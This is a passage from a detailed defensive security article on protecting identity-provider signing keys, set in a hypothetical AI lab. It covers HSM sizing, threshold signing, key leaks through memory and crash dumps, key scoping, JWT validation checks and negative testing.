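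Single sign-on complicates this because the engineer touches her security key once in the morning and then opens twenty applications, so nineteen of her tokens are issued without fresh evidence. The signing service could keep its own record of her session and issue later tokens based on it. An intruder on the login server could then misuse sessions that are open during the intrusion, but could not impersonate someone on vacation. For the few applications that give access to model weights, the service could require a new touch every time.

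Companies that hold cryptocurrency have more experience with this problem, since one bad signature can cost them money they cannot recover. *state of the art of private key security in blockchain ops*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a separate module that approves each transaction and a signer that checks the approval before signing. It warns that if the signer trusts every message in its queue, anyone who can insert a message can bypass the approval. The approval module should therefore sign its approvals. A login server's reports need the same protection on their way to the signing service.

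AWS describes another arrangement, in which the company Turnkey generates keys inside enclaves and controls access to them with policies. If the policy check and the key were in the same protected environment, an intruder could not submit an unchecked digest between them. Some HSMs can run a customer's own code for the same reason, but that code adds its own bugs and may take the device outside the configuration its certification covers.

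With any of these designs, the signing service becomes the main target. It is easier to defend than a login server because it has no public web pages and needs to do very little. Whoever can change its code or policy can still make it sign anything, so the lab should divide that power among teams. One can administer the HSM, another can run the signing service, and a third can hold the logs. Two people should have to approve any change to the service's code. Certificate authorities go further and require several people to be present for important operations, but a service that signs hundreds of tokens a second cannot do that for each signature.

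A rate limit on all token signing offers limited protection because an intruder may need only one forged token. If the lab normally issues up to 300 tokens a second and sets the limit at 400, an intruder could forge 100 a second without exceeding it. Limits on individual applications are more useful. If about twenty people a day open the application that manages model weights, the signing service can sign 25 requests a day for it and hold any others until someone reviews them.

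### Splitting the key among several signers

Threshold signing removes the single place from which an attacker can steal or misuse the key. In its simplest form for RSA, a setup program splits the private number into three shares, with

$$d = d_1 + d_2 + d_3.$$

Each of three servers receives one share. To sign the padded digest $p$, each server raises $p$ to the power of its own share. Multiplying the three results gives the usual signature:

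$$p^{d_1} \cdot p^{d_2} \cdot p^{d_3} \bmod n = p^d \bmod n = s.$$

Relying parties verify $s$ as before and need not know that the key is split. An attacker who steals one or two shares cannot sign. In this version, signing stops if any server fails, but Victor Shoup's *Practical Threshold Signatures* (2000) gives a method in which a chosen number of servers, such as two out of three, is enough to sign.

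Splitting the key does not by itself prevent signing-oracle abuse. If all three servers sign whatever the login server sends them, an intruder on the login server can collect all three partial signatures. Each server has to check the evidence of authentication independently. Ideally, each should also run different software under a different administrator, so that one software flaw or stolen administrator password doesn't compromise all three.

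Blockdaemon, a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, sells a product that works broadly this way. The product computes each signature from distributed key shares without ever assembling the key, and runs each policy node in an isolated environment. It also refreshes the shares. In schemes of this kind, an attacker can't combine a share stolen before a refresh with one stolen after it. The Ethereum IPTF argues that custody claims based on an enclave mean little to users until several operators share the signing.

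Threshold signing has considerable drawbacks. Each signature has to wait for messages between servers, and the lab must keep more machines running to issue any tokens. In the simple RSA scheme, the program that splits the key briefly holds all of it, so the lab has to trust that program or use a slower method of creating the shares jointly. Elliptic-curve signatures need more complicated protocols, and some of these have been insecure. In 2023 the company Fireblocks disclosed flaws it named BitForge, which let attackers extract complete keys from widely used threshold-signing software. Standards are also still being developed. According to NIST's *News & Updates*, the institute held talks in September and October 2026 to preview schemes that researchers plan to submit to it.

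For ordinary staff logins, a well-built signing service in front of an HSM is probably enough. Threshold signing makes more sense for a separate key that signs only the tokens that grant access to model weights. That key would sign so few tokens that a half-second delay would be acceptable.

### How many HSMs a lab would need

Engineers often object that HSMs are too slow to sign every token. The hypothetical lab can test this by estimating how many tokens it must sign per second. Suppose its 5,000 employees each open 20 applications in the same 15 minutes of the morning. That requires 100,000 tokens in 900 seconds, or about 111 a second. The lab also runs 200,000 programs, including training jobs and AI agents, and each needs three new tokens an hour. If the renewals are spread evenly, they add 600,000 tokens an hour, or about 167 a second, which brings the total to about 278 a second.

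Thales lists 1,000 RSA-2048 signatures a second for the slowest model in its Luna 7 series of HSMs and 10,000 for the fastest. Microsoft reports about 1,100 for each instance of its Managed HSM service. Any one of these could handle the lab's morning peak, and a second at another site would cover a failure. Cloud providers have rented dedicated HSMs for around $1.50 an hour, or about $13,000 a year each, a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models.

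Restarts are harder to handle. If a cluster fails and all 200,000 programs request their three tokens within a minute of coming back, the lab needs 10,000 signatures a second. It could buy the fastest model and a spare, or have each program wait a random time of up to ten minutes before its request, which would cut the load to about 1,000 a second. Two of the slower devices together could then handle both this load and the morning logins, with a third as a spare. Signing speed also depends on the algorithm. Microsoft's published rate for P-256, a common elliptic curve, is only about 260 signatures a second, although P-256 is faster than RSA on the Thales devices.

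The objection is stronger for a global identity provider. A provider with a billion users who each receive 50 tokens a day signs an average of about 579,000 tokens a second. If the peak is twice that, it needs about 116 of the fastest devices, plus spares, spread across many regions so that logins do not wait on a distant data center. That is expensive, but a company of that size can easily afford it. Keeping all those devices available is harder, since a region that loses its HSMs cannot issue new tokens.

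Hardware is also moving closer to the servers. ABI Research's *The HSM Battle for the Cloud* describes a custom Microsoft chip, the Azure integrated HSM, that sits inside the host server and avoids the delay of a network request. It is now certified at FIPS 140-3 Level 3, up from Level 2 in October 2025. A provider without such chips can use an HSM to authorize short-lived signing keys and let confidential virtual machines sign with them. Each key then stays in a server's memory for hours or days, where a memory leak could expose it.

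## How keys leak through memory, crash dumps and debugging systems

A signing key held in software must be in a server's memory whenever the server signs. Routine maintenance can copy it from there to places that nobody thinks of as key storage. Suppose the invented lab had no HSM and kept lab-key-7 in an encrypted file, which the login server decrypted at startup.

### From the login server to an engineer's debugging tools

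The login server decodes the file's contents into numbers and passes them to a cryptographic library, and each stage can leave a copy in memory. Besides $d$, the library stores the two primes, $q$ and $r$, whose product is $n$, because they speed up signing. Well-written software overwrites a buffer with zeros before releasing it. But a compiler may delete that step because the program never reads the buffer again, and languages such as Java move data around in memory and leave the old bytes behind. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) reports finding several copies of an Apache web server's private key in the computer's memory.

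When memory runs short, the operating system moves idle data to an area of the disk called swap. A program can keep a key out of swap by locking the memory that holds it, but the lock does not cover stray copies of the key, and hibernation writes even locked memory to disk. Encrypting swap with a random key that disappears at shutdown is safer.

Many login servers are virtual machines, and an administrator often takes a snapshot before an upgrade in case it fails. If the snapshot includes memory, it includes the key. The host copies the memory from outside, so locks inside the virtual machine have no effect, and wiping the key later does not remove it from the snapshot. Administrators are supposed to delete snapshots once the upgrade works, but they sometimes forget.

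If the login server crashes, Linux can save the program's memory, including any signing key it holds, to a file called a core dump. The program has already stopped, so it cannot wipe the key first. By default, only administrators can read dumps of privileged programs, and the software that manages dumps usually deletes old ones, but an engineer may have copied one by then.

Many companies also send crash data to a central reporting service. To save space, the service often collects a reduced dump containing little more than each thread's stack, the working memory for its current function calls. This leaves out most copies of the key, but if a thread crashed while signing, its stack may contain part of the key. The service may also remove fields with names like "password", but filtering by name doesn't remove a key stored as a raw number in a memory image.

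When the reduced dump does not explain the crash, an engineer moves the full dump to a debugging server, often on the corporate network. A scanner should find any key before the file leaves production. Microsoft's unconfirmed explanation for the 2023 theft was that a key got past such checks. Microsoft (2023) listed better credential scanning of its debugging environment among its fixes. At the lab, ten administrators might have access to the login server, while several hundred engineers might have access to the debugging server.

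Nightly backups copy everything on the disk, including dumps and the swap area. Like many companies, the lab had made its backups impossible to alter for months as a defense against ransomware, so it could not remove the key from them. It could only retire the key, which made every copy useless for forging tokens. Keys get into logs more simply, for example when a program prints its whole configuration at startup. Log filters remove values with known names, so a developer who renames a setting can unknowingly let a key into the logs.

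### Recognizing a key in memory

A private key is easy to find in a server's memory, even though a 2048-bit private number takes up only 256 bytes and the server may have tens of gigabytes. Shamir and van Someren (1999), in *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys*, proposed looking for unusually random data, since keys lack the regular patterns of program code and text. Halderman and colleagues objected that this method raises many false alarms because compressed files also look random.

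Searching the Apache machine's memory for the RSA modulus $n$, which anyone can get from the server's public key, worked better. Every match was part of a copy of the public or private key. A search for the byte pattern that begins a private key in the standard format found several copies of the key, with no false alarms. A search for the standard's identifier for RSA keys, which other researchers had suggested, produced only false alarms.

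The paper is better known for the cold-boot attack, in which someone with physical access cuts a computer's power, restarts it and copies what remains in memory. On the machines tested, memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose its contents completely at normal temperatures. Chips cooled to −50 °C with a can of compressed air typically lost less than 1% of their bits after ten minutes without power.

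An RSA key contains enough redundancy to repair such damage. Number the bits of $q$ and $r$ from the lowest. Since $n = qr$ and both primes are odd,

$$q_i + r_i \equiv n_i + c_i \pmod 2,$$

where $c_i$ depends only on the bits below position $i$. Someone who has worked out the lower bits therefore has two possibilities for the next pair instead of four. The direction of decay usually settles the choice. If the cells in one region all decay toward 0, any bit that still reads 1 is almost certainly correct. With a decay rate of 4%, the researchers rebuilt 2048-bit keys in a median of 4.5 seconds, and at 6% it took two and a half minutes.

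Cold-boot attacks are a greater danger to a stolen laptop than to a server in a guarded data center, but the same mathematics makes partial redaction of a dump nearly useless. Anyone with the public key can compute the rest of the private key from the private exponent $d$ or from either prime, $q$ or $r$. The lower half of one prime is also enough, which is only 64 bytes for a 2048-bit key.

### Why scanners miss keys

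Most secret scanners target source code, where a private key usually appears as text under a standard heading. The copy that a cryptographic library keeps in memory has no heading, and on ordinary servers its bytes are often in the reverse order from the key file. A search for the file's contents will not find a reversed copy.

Text encodings can also hide keys from scanners. Web software often uses Base64, which turns every three bytes into four characters, so the same key is encoded differently depending on its position in the data. The word "key" becomes "a2V5". With one "x" in front of it the result is "eGtleQ==", and with two it is "eHhrZXk=". A scanner has to search for all three forms. Compression changes the bytes completely, so the scanner must unpack a compressed dump before searching it. Some scanners skip very large files to save time, so they may miss full dumps, which are among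 the largest files a company has.

The lab can do better than a general-purpose scanner because it knows which keys it is looking for. Its scanner could take each 128-byte block of an unpacked dump and test whether the block, read as a number, divides $n$. In practice only $q$ and $r$ will. A 16-gigabyte dump has about two billion blocks that start on an eight-byte boundary, where programs normally place such numbers. At a microsecond per division, the scan takes a little over half an hour on one processor core. The scan needs only the public key, so it does not create another copy of the private key.

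This test would still miss a prime encoded as text or cut off at the end of a reduced dump. Elliptic-curve keys have no primes to find, so the scanner must compute the public key for each candidate instead. At 20 microseconds per candidate, scanning the same dump would take about 11 hours on one core.

The lab can measure how often its scanner misses keys by using test keys that no relying party trusts. It should load them into the login server, crash the server on purpose, and follow the dumps through compression, upload and copying. If the scanner finds all 300 test keys, the lab can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. That figure applies only to the formats and routes the lab tested, so it should repeat the test for each new crash-reporting tool.

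### Flaws that let outsiders read memory

Software flaws can disclose memory without a crash or a dump. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in April 2014 in OpenSSL, an encryption library used by a large share of the world's web servers. Without logging in, an attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory. Ordinary server logs did not record the attack.

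Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, doubted that private keys could leak this way and invited the public to attack a test server. Two people recovered its key the same day, one with about 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000. OpenSSL had left copies of a prime in memory it had released, and an attacker could recognize the prime because it divided $n$.

In March 2026 a similar flaw affected identity providers directly. Citrix NetScaler, an appliance that manages network traffic and remote access, leaked the contents of its memory when configured as a SAML identity provider. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) dates the disclosure to 23 March and CISA's listing of the flaw as exploited to 30 March. The security company watchTowr saw attacks from 27 March. Its report, *Please, We Beg, Just One Weekend Free Of Appliances*, says the flaw's identifier, CVE-2026-3055, covers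 at least two separate leaks. Each request returned different fragments of memory, and within a few minutes of repeated requests the researchers had a logged-in administrator's session identifier.

The flaw may also have exposed signing keys, but this is less certain. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27202 · Citrix · Netscaler Adc+1* (2026) lists private keys among the data that could leak, but watchTowr demonstrated only session theft. Even if the flaw did not leak the signing key, an intruder with an administrator's session may be able to export it or change the login settings. Any organization that used a vulnerable appliance as its identity provider should have replaced the signing key, because it could not easily rule out a leak.

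Crash handlers have also had flaws. *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (2025), by the security company Qualys, describes two race conditions in the programs that save core dumps on Linux. Before letting a user read a dump, each program checked whether the crashed process had special privileges. An attacker with an ordinary account could crash a privileged process and quickly replace it with a harmless one. The program then checked the wrong process and gave the attacker the privileged one's memory. Qualys used this to obtain password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords.

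CVE-2025-5054 affected Apport, Ubuntu's crash handler, and CVE-2025-4598 affected systemd-coredump, the default handler on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Qualys (2025) lists every Ubuntu release since 16.04 as affected. Debian was safe by default because it installs no crash handler.

While preparing the advisory, Qualys found a more powerful attack on systemd-coredump. Some services start with full privileges and then switch to the account of the user they are serving. That user could crash such a service and read what it had loaded before the switch. Qualys used this attack to obtain half of the private key that identifies a server to people who connect over SSH, the standard protocol for remote administration.

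Developers have since fixed both handlers, but both had earlier flaws. Researchers exploited the same kind of race in Apport in 2015, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and the check that Qualys bypassed in systemd-coredump was the fix for a flaw disclosed in 2022. File permissions are therefore weak protection for a dump that contains a signing key.

A Linux flaw disclosed on 15 May 2026, CVE-2026-46333, exposed complete SSH host keys. Canonical's *CVE-2026-46333 (ssh-keysign-pwn) Linux kernel vulnerability mitigations* (2026) explains that an ordinary user could access files that a privileged program still had open as it exited. The flaw had been in Linux since November 2016, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Linux Kernel Flaw Leaks SSH Keys and Password Hashes*. SSH host keys sign connections rather than login tokens, but a token-signing key stored in a file has the same weakness if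 a privileged helper program opens it.

All these Linux attacks require an account on the machine. A login server should have few ordinary users, but an intruder who breaks in through a web application often starts with the limited rights of an ordinary account.

On 29 September 2026, OpenSSL fixed another flaw that can leak the contents of memory. The Hacker News' *OpenSSL Fixes High-Severity DTLS Flaw That Can Leak Heap Memory Unencrypted* (2026) reports no attacks, and OpenSSL has not said whether an attacker can trigger the leak. The flaw affects only programs that use OpenSSL for DTLS, a protocol for traffic such as internet calls, so a login server that handles only web traffic would not be exposed.

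### Protecting dumps that engineers still need

The most useful change is to move signing into a small process of its own. A flaw like Heartbleed in the web server then exposes only the web server's memory. The login server, which is far more likely to crash than the signing process, no longer holds the key, so its crash dumps can't contain it. The operating system enforces this separation, and a flaw in the operating system can defeat it, so running the signing process on another machine is safer. In either case, an intruder on the login server can still request signatures.

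Even if an HSM holds the key, a dump of the login server may contain the password the server uses to request signatures, along with users' passwords and bearer tokens. The lab still has to protect these dumps.

Linux also lets a program exclude parts of its memory from core dumps. OpenSSL can reserve such an area for private keys, but the application has to turn the feature on. Excluding the key rarely makes a crash harder to diagnose. The exclusion does not cover temporary copies elsewhere in the program, and host snapshots still include the excluded memory.

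Encrypting the key in memory between uses protects it against slow, error-prone reads of memory, but not against a full core dump. Sophos (2019) describes RAMBleed, an attack that researchers used to read an OpenSSH private key from memory without administrator rights. They recovered 0.3 bits a second with 82% accuracy and needed about 4,200 bits, which would take nearly four hours. OpenSSH responded by encrypting idle keys under a key derived from 16 kilobytes of random data. Reading all of that data at the same speed would take five days, and a single wrong bit would produce the wrong decryption key. A full core dump contains both the random data and the encrypted key, so anyone who obtains the dump can decrypt the key.

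Disabling dumps is the simplest option, and how much it hinders debugging depends on how widely the lab applies it. In 2025, Qualys suggested turning them off for all privileged programs as a stopgap, which left administrators unable to analyze those programs' crashes. Canonical's temporary defense in 2026 stopped ordinary users from running debuggers. Either would be a nuisance as a permanent rule across a company. Disabling dumps is worthwhile for one small signing process, because engineers can usually diagnose a short program from its error messages and a test copy with a worthless key.

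The lab should keep dumps of the login server but encrypt them as the crash handler writes them, so only a small team can open them. This protects the copies in backups and on shared storage, but not the memory before encryption or the machine where an engineer later opens the file. That machine should be inside the production network, with the debugging tools already installed, so engineers can examine the dump there and take out only their findings. Because the machine will then contain many secrets that an attacker can read by taking over an engineer's account, the lab should delete each dump when the investigation ends.

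These restrictions are hardest to follow during an outage. If the lab's identity provider goes down, 5,000 employees cannot open new applications, and 200,000 programs lose access as their tokens expire. An engineer trying to restore service will copy the crash dump to wherever the tools work, even if the policy forbids it, unless the approved route is nearly as fast. The lab should have at least two people on call who can open an encrypted dump within minutes, and should practice doing so.

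If a process that held a signing key produces a dump despite these precautions, the safest response is to treat the key as leaked and replace it. Automatic rotation makes this easy, but if replacement takes a weekend of manual work, someone is likely to argue that it's unnecessary because the dump probably didn't contain the key.

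## Limiting what each key may sign for, and checking it

An organization can give each customer or environment its own signing key, so that a stolen key exposes only some accounts. This works only if relying parties reject tokens signed with the wrong key. Microsoft had separate consumer and enterprise keys in 2023, but its mail system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key for enterprise mail.

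A key's scope is the set of tenants (customers' separate areas within a shared service), audiences and environments where its signatures are meant to be accepted. An RSA key can sign any digest, so only the software that requests signatures and the software that checks them can limit its scope. A thief with a copy of the key bypasses the requesting software.

### What one stolen key exposes

Suppose a hosted identity provider has 10,000 tenants, each with 500 accounts and 20 applications. A hundred of the tenants are government agencies. Each tenant also has a test copy of its setup, with invented users.

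| Arrangement | Keys to manage | Real accounts exposed by one theft | Applications exposed per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global key | 1 | 5,000,000 | 20 |
| One key per environment (test, production, government) | 3 | None, 4,950,000 or 50,000 | 20 |
| One key per tenant, plus one for its test copy | 20,000 | 500, or none for a test key | 20 |
| One key per tenant and application, plus test keys | 400,000 | 500, or none for a test key | 1 |

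Separating the environments requires only two extra keys. It protects the agencies from a theft on the commercial side and everyone from a theft on the test servers, which developers usually guard less carefully. Giving each tenant its own key does the most to reduce the number of accounts a stolen key exposes. Using a separate key for each application or audience doesn't reduce that number, but it limits the thief to one application.

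The invented lab is a single tenant, so a key limited to one tenant would still expose all 5,000 employees if compromised. Dividing keys by audience and environment would help more. Four keys would provide much of the benefit: one for staff logins, one for programs, one for the application that manages model weights, and one for testing.

If relying parties do not check scope, extra keys make matters worse. Suppose each key has a one in 100,000 chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With a global key, that is also the chance of losing all five million accounts. With 20,000 keys and no scope checks, any one of them opens every account, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is

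$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{20{,}000} \approx 0.18.$$

With scope checks, the average loss is 50 accounts a year, the same as with the global key, but one theft exposes 500 accounts instead of five million. This smaller worst case is a good trade for most customers, and it gives an attacker less reason to spend a year going after any one key.

In practice, key thefts are not independent. If one server has permission to use all 20,000 keys, an intruder there can use them all, even if every key is in an HSM. The provider therefore has to divide the signing servers and their HSM credentials as well, at least between environments. Many HSMs also have room for only thousands of keys. A provider with more has to store most of them encrypted outside the device and load each one when needed, which means giving up the non-extractable setting.

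### How AWS and Oracle divide their keys

The Cyber Safety Review Board describes two large cloud providers whose designs avoid a global key. At AWS, each customer's programs have their own secrets, and a program signs every request it sends instead of presenting a bearer token. It does not sign with the secret directly. It first derives a narrower key in four steps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
k_{\text{date}} &= \mathrm{HMAC}(\text{``AWS4''} \,\|\, k_{\text{secret}},\ \text{date})\\
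k_{\text{region}} &= \mathrm{HMAC}(k_{\text{date}},\ \text{region})\\
k_{\text{service}} &= \mathrm{HMAC}(k_{\text{region}},\ \text{service})\\
k_{\text{signing}} &= \mathrm{HMAC}(k_{\text{service}},\ \text{``aws4\_request''})
\end{aligned}
$$

The sign $\|$ means joining two pieces of text. HMAC is a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a 256-bit value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or work back from the value to the key. The program uses $k_{\text{signing}}$ to compute one more HMAC, over the request itself, including its time and a hash of its contents.

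To check a request, a storage server in Frankfurt needs only the key for storage in Frankfurt on the date of the request. Someone who steals that key can forge one customer's requests to one service in one region for a short time. The thief cannot derive the key for the database service, or for Tokyo, because that would mean reversing an HMAC. AWS has more than 30 regions and 200 services, so one secret yields over 6,000 keys a day. Nobody has to store or distribute these keys, since both sides compute the one they need.

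HMAC uses the same key to sign and to check, so AWS must hold a copy of every customer's secret. A thief who stole all the secrets from that central store could do about as much as one with a global key. For requests that may go to any of several regions, AWS has a variant that derives an elliptic-curve key pair, so the regions need only the public key.

Request signing would not stop the attack on the lab's model weights described earlier. The attacker exchanges a forged token for temporary credentials, which include a genuine secret, and then uses that secret to sign every request correctly.

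Oracle gives each customer its own key pair. A relying party needs only that customer's public key, so an intruder on the relying party's server won't find a private key there to sign with. The relying party must check each token against the public key of the customer whose data the user wants. If it tries every customer's key until one fits, it will accept a token signed with any customer's key for every customer's data.

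Separate key pairs also help less if an intruder can copy many of them at once. In March 2025 a hacker offered to sell about six million records from Oracle login servers. The records reportedly included key files and affected more than 140,000 tenants. Oracle denied any breach of its current cloud and later told customers that the hacker had reached two obsolete servers. It is unclear whether any of the files contained a usable signing key.

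### A separate secret for each pair

Systems that sign tokens with shared secrets can limit the damage from a leak by using a different secret for each pair of issuer and relying party. If the lab's identity provider used one secret for all 20 applications, an intruder in the cafeteria's ordering system could forge tokens for the cloud console. If each application had its own secret, the intruder could forge tokens only for the ordering system, which would add little to the access they already had.

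Galluzzo and Regenscheid object that signing with shared secrets complicates rotation, scales badly and increases the need for key protection. The hosted provider above would need 200,000 secrets for its live applications, and customers' servers would hold a second copy of each. The lab could also no longer tell from a signature whether the identity provider or the application had made a token.

Developers sometimes choose a password as the shared secret. Anyone who captures a token can guess passwords on their own machine until one reproduces the token's signature. For this reason, Sheffer and colleagues forbid using a memorable password directly as a key.

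### The NIST scoping rules

In November 2023 NIST added IA-13, a control for identity providers, to its catalogue of security controls for federal systems. Part of it calls for systems to verify the source and integrity of tokens before granting access. Interagency Report 8587 explains how to apply the control. According to Pogorelec, the final report covers limits on how signing keys can be used and how to verify tokens before granting access.

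The December 2025 draft requires organizations to scope each signing key "at the lowest reasonable level," for example to one tenant, one customer or a set of customers. A key generated for one segment must not work in another. In the draft's example, a cloud provider protects its commercial and government keys differently, and a commercial key should not be valid in a tenant approved for federal use.

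The draft makes both the authorization service and the individual application responsible for checking. Applications must confirm a token's scope as well as its signature. Every token must name its audience, and a relying party must reject any token whose audience is missing or incorrect and should raise a security alert immediately. The alert seems worthwhile because a misdirected token in a stable system usually means a configuration mistake or an attack.

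Two organizations that accept each other's tokens must have a trust agreement, and under the draft, the agreement should state what each key may sign for. The draft does not define "reasonable," so a provider could defend either 3 keys or 20,000, though it would have a harder time defending a single key that worked for both commercial and federal tenants. NIST asked reviewers to report practical difficulties with scoping.

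### Checking a token, step by step

A relying party has to read parts of a token before it can trust them, because the header names the key and the claims name the issuer. It should use these values only to choose among options already in its own configuration. For the lab's cloud console, the configuration might be:

```
issuer      lab-identity-provider
key set     the address the lab entered at setup
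algorithm   RS256
tenant      lab-production
audience    cloud-console
```

The console should then make these checks in order, and stop at the first failure.

1. **Algorithm.** The console accepts only the algorithms on its own list, and uses each key with only one of them. If the token could choose, a forger could name "none," the value for an unsigned token, which some libraries have accepted. A forger could also change "RS256" to "HS256," which stands for HMAC with a shared secret. A careless library then uses the RSA public key as the secret. Since anyone can download the public key, anyone can produce a signature that passes. Tim McLean, a security researcher, published this attack, known as algorithm confusion, in 2015.

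2. **Issuer.** The issuer in the token must exactly match the one in the configuration. An application that accepts any issuer will accept an attacker's own identity provider, with properly published keys and tokens for any employee the attacker likes. An application that compares only the beginning of the issuer's address has nearly the same problem, because an attacker may be able to register a longer address that starts the same way.

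3. **Key and signature.** The console looks for the key identifier only in that issuer's published key set, and verifies the signature with the key it finds there. A token's header may also contain a web address for fetching the key, or even the key itself. If the console trusts either, a forger can sign with a new key and supply the matching public key. If the console keeps several issuers' keys in one pool, each issuer can sign tokens in the others' names.

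4. **Tenant.** The issuer and the key must both have authority over the tenant whose data the user wants. Without this check, a customer of a shared identity provider may be able to enter another customer's account.

5. **Audience.** The token must name the cloud console. Otherwise anyone who runs a less important application can take the tokens that employees present there and use them at the console.

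6. **Times.** The current time must fall between the token's start and its expiry. An application that skips this check will accept a token from last year's logs.

Some of these omissions are easy to make. Many libraries have one function that only reads a token's claims and another that also verifies the signature. Both give the same result on every genuine token, so a developer who calls the first by mistake will see nothing unusual in normal use.

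Fetching a key from an address in the token is dangerous even if the console later rejects the key. An attacker can put an internal system's address in the token and make the console send a request there from inside the lab's network. Sheffer and colleagues recommend allowing only listed addresses. They also warn that an attacker can write the key identifier, so a relying party that pastes it into a database query may let the attacker change the query.

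### An issuer's authority over a tenant

An application for a single company can often do without a separate tenant check, because its configured issuer covers only that company. A shared application has to accept many issuers, or one issuer that serves many tenants, so it needs a table showing which issuer and which keys may sign for each tenant. A provider that publishes several segments' keys in one list can help by labeling each key with the issuer allowed to use it, as Microsoft does, but the label helps only if relying parties read it.

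*One Token to rule them all* (2025), by the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema, describes a severe flaw he found at Microsoft. Microsoft's services used undocumented "actor tokens" to call one another on a user's behalf. Azure AD Graph, an old directory interface, accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Anyone with their own tenant could have impersonated any user, including administrators, in almost any other company's tenant. The attack needed no stolen key, so keeping the signing keys in an HSM would not have prevented it. Mollema reported the flaw in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it within days and found no sign of abuse.

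An application can make a similar mistake when it looks up the user. In June 2023 the identity company Descope described a flaw it called nOAuth in applications that recognized users by the email address in a Microsoft token. An administrator of any tenant could give a user someone else's email address, and Microsoft would sign a genuine token containing it. The application would then open the victim's account. Two years later, the security company Semperis tested 104 applications and found that nine were still vulnerable.

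The remedy is to identify a user by the issuer and subject together, so that the same employee number from two issuers refers to two people. Email addresses are then used only for contact. Sheffer and colleagues require applications to check that the subject, or the issuer-subject pair, is valid and to reject the token if it is not.

### RFC 8725 and its revision

RFC 8725, the IETF's February 2020 advice on validating JWTs, requires an application to confirm that the signing key belongs to the issuer named in the token. The revision draft by Sheffer and colleagues, dated 21 August 2026, would replace that RFC and keeps the requirement. The rule was two years old when Microsoft's mail developers moved to the combined key list in 2022. But the text leaves each application to determine which keys an issuer owns.

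The revision keeps the older advice and adds defenses against newer attacks. Three of these attacks can let someone forge a token without a signing key:

- Some software blocked the algorithm name "none" but treated "noNE" as the same algorithm when it came to process the token. The revision tells libraries to list what they allow instead of what they forbid, since nobody can foresee every spelling.
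- A sender can encrypt a JWT to the recipient's public key. Anyone can do that, so successful decryption says nothing about who sent the token. Some software nevertheless counted it as a valid signature. The revision requires libraries to let the recipient tell signed tokens from encrypted ones.
- A signed message can take a compact form, with its parts separated by periods, or a longer form written in JSON. An attacker could build a message in the longer form so that the library verified one set of claims and the application read another. The revision tells relying parties to reject any token with characters outside the compact form, such as braces or quotation marks.

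The revision also expands the advice on labeling tokens by type. An issuer may sign login tokens, access tokens and logout notices with the same key, and an application that confuses them may accept one in place of another. New kinds of token should have a distinct label in the header. Developers cannot require a label on older kinds without rejecting valid tokens, but they can reject any token with the wrong label. Using separate keys, audiences or issuers for each kind of token would also prevent the confusion.

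The revision forbids libraries from processing an unsigned token unless the application explicitly asks them to, which makes it harder to accept one by accident. Its remaining additions mostly protect servers from overload. One recommends rejecting encrypted tokens that require more than about 1.2 million rounds of password hashing. Another recommends limiting a token's size after decompression, and mentions a library that stops at 250 kilobytes.

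### Shared libraries and their limits

Most application developers should use a shared library for these checks rather than write their own. Specialists can then write the checks once, and a single update can fix a mistake in every application that uses the library. Sheffer and colleagues therefore assign many duties to the library, including enforcing the algorithm list and matching each key to its algorithm.

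The developer has to specify which issuer, tenant and audience an application should accept. Many libraries treat these settings as optional and skip the check if a setting is missing. A safer library fails to start unless all of them are set, and has no function that returns the claims of an unverified token. A developer who forgets the audience then gets an error at startup instead of a vulnerability that could go unnoticed for years.

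A flaw in a shared library affects every application at once. In March 2025 GitHub disclosed two flaws in ruby-saml, a widely used library for checking SAML assertions. The library read each document with two different XML parsers, and an attacker could write a document that the two parsed differently. With one validly signed document from an organization, the attacker could log in as any of its users. GitLab, which hosts source code for many companies, used the library and had to release an urgent update. The lab is still better off with one library that specialists examine than with 20 separate sets of checks that nobody examines.

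Some old applications cannot validate tokens. The lab can put a proxy in front of them that validates the tokens and passes on the user's name. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that such proxies add complexity and possible vulnerabilities. The old application must refuse connections that do not come through the proxy, or an attacker can connect directly and claim to be anyone.

### Testing with tokens that should fail

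Most tests of a login system confirm that valid users can get in. These tests cannot detect a missing check, because a valid token passes with or without it. The lab also needs negative tests, which present a faulty token and succeed only if the application rejects it.

Each faulty token should differ from an acceptable one in only one way. If a test token has the wrong audience and has also expired, the application may reject it because it has expired and pass the test without ever checking the audience. The lab should confirm that the application accepts the unaltered token before testing the faulty ones.

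A genuine token for another application is a good test of the audience check, and the lab can safely use one in production if the token belongs to a test user with no permissions. Testing key scope is harder because it requires a token with enterprise claims and a consumer signature. Genuine consumer tokens would probably not have revealed the flaw in Microsoft's mail system, because their issuer matches their signature.

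The lab should make such tokens only in a test environment, with substitute keys that production does not trust. Otherwise it would be building a service that signs forged tokens on request. The test environment needs a substitute for each of the lab's four keys and must run the same validation code as production, with settings that differ only in their names and addresses.

For each application, the lab could test the three wrong keys and one fault for each of the other five checks. That makes eight tests per application and 160 for all 20. This is few enough to run every time someone changes an application, its library or the address of its key set. If Microsoft had run a wrong-key test when the mail system changed endpoints, it would very likely have found the flaw before the attackers did.

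### The cost of many keys

Engineers reasonably object that more keys lead to more configuration errors. If staff entered the settings for 400,000 keys by hand and made one mistake per hundred keys, they would make 4,000 mistakes.

Most such mistakes make the relying party look for the wrong key and refuse valid tokens, so users are locked out and complain within minutes. The repair is more dangerous, because an engineer under pressure may restore service by accepting any issuer or any key on the list. The complaints then stop, but the application stays open to forgery until someone tests it.

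Automation removes most of the manual work. A program can use one record to create a tenant's key, publish it and configure the tenant's applications, and can run the negative tests before any change takes effect. Microsoft's Entra ID creates a separate signing certificate for each SAML application by default, so per-application keys are manageable at scale. AWS avoids most of the record-keeping by deriving keys from names that both sides already know.

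An organization without that automation should have fewer keys. The lab's four keys separate the systems whose compromise would matter most, and are few enough for a small team to track. Splitting the staff key again, into one key for each ordinary application, would probably not be worth the trouble while the same signing server had access to them all.

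## Rotating keys when relying parties cache them

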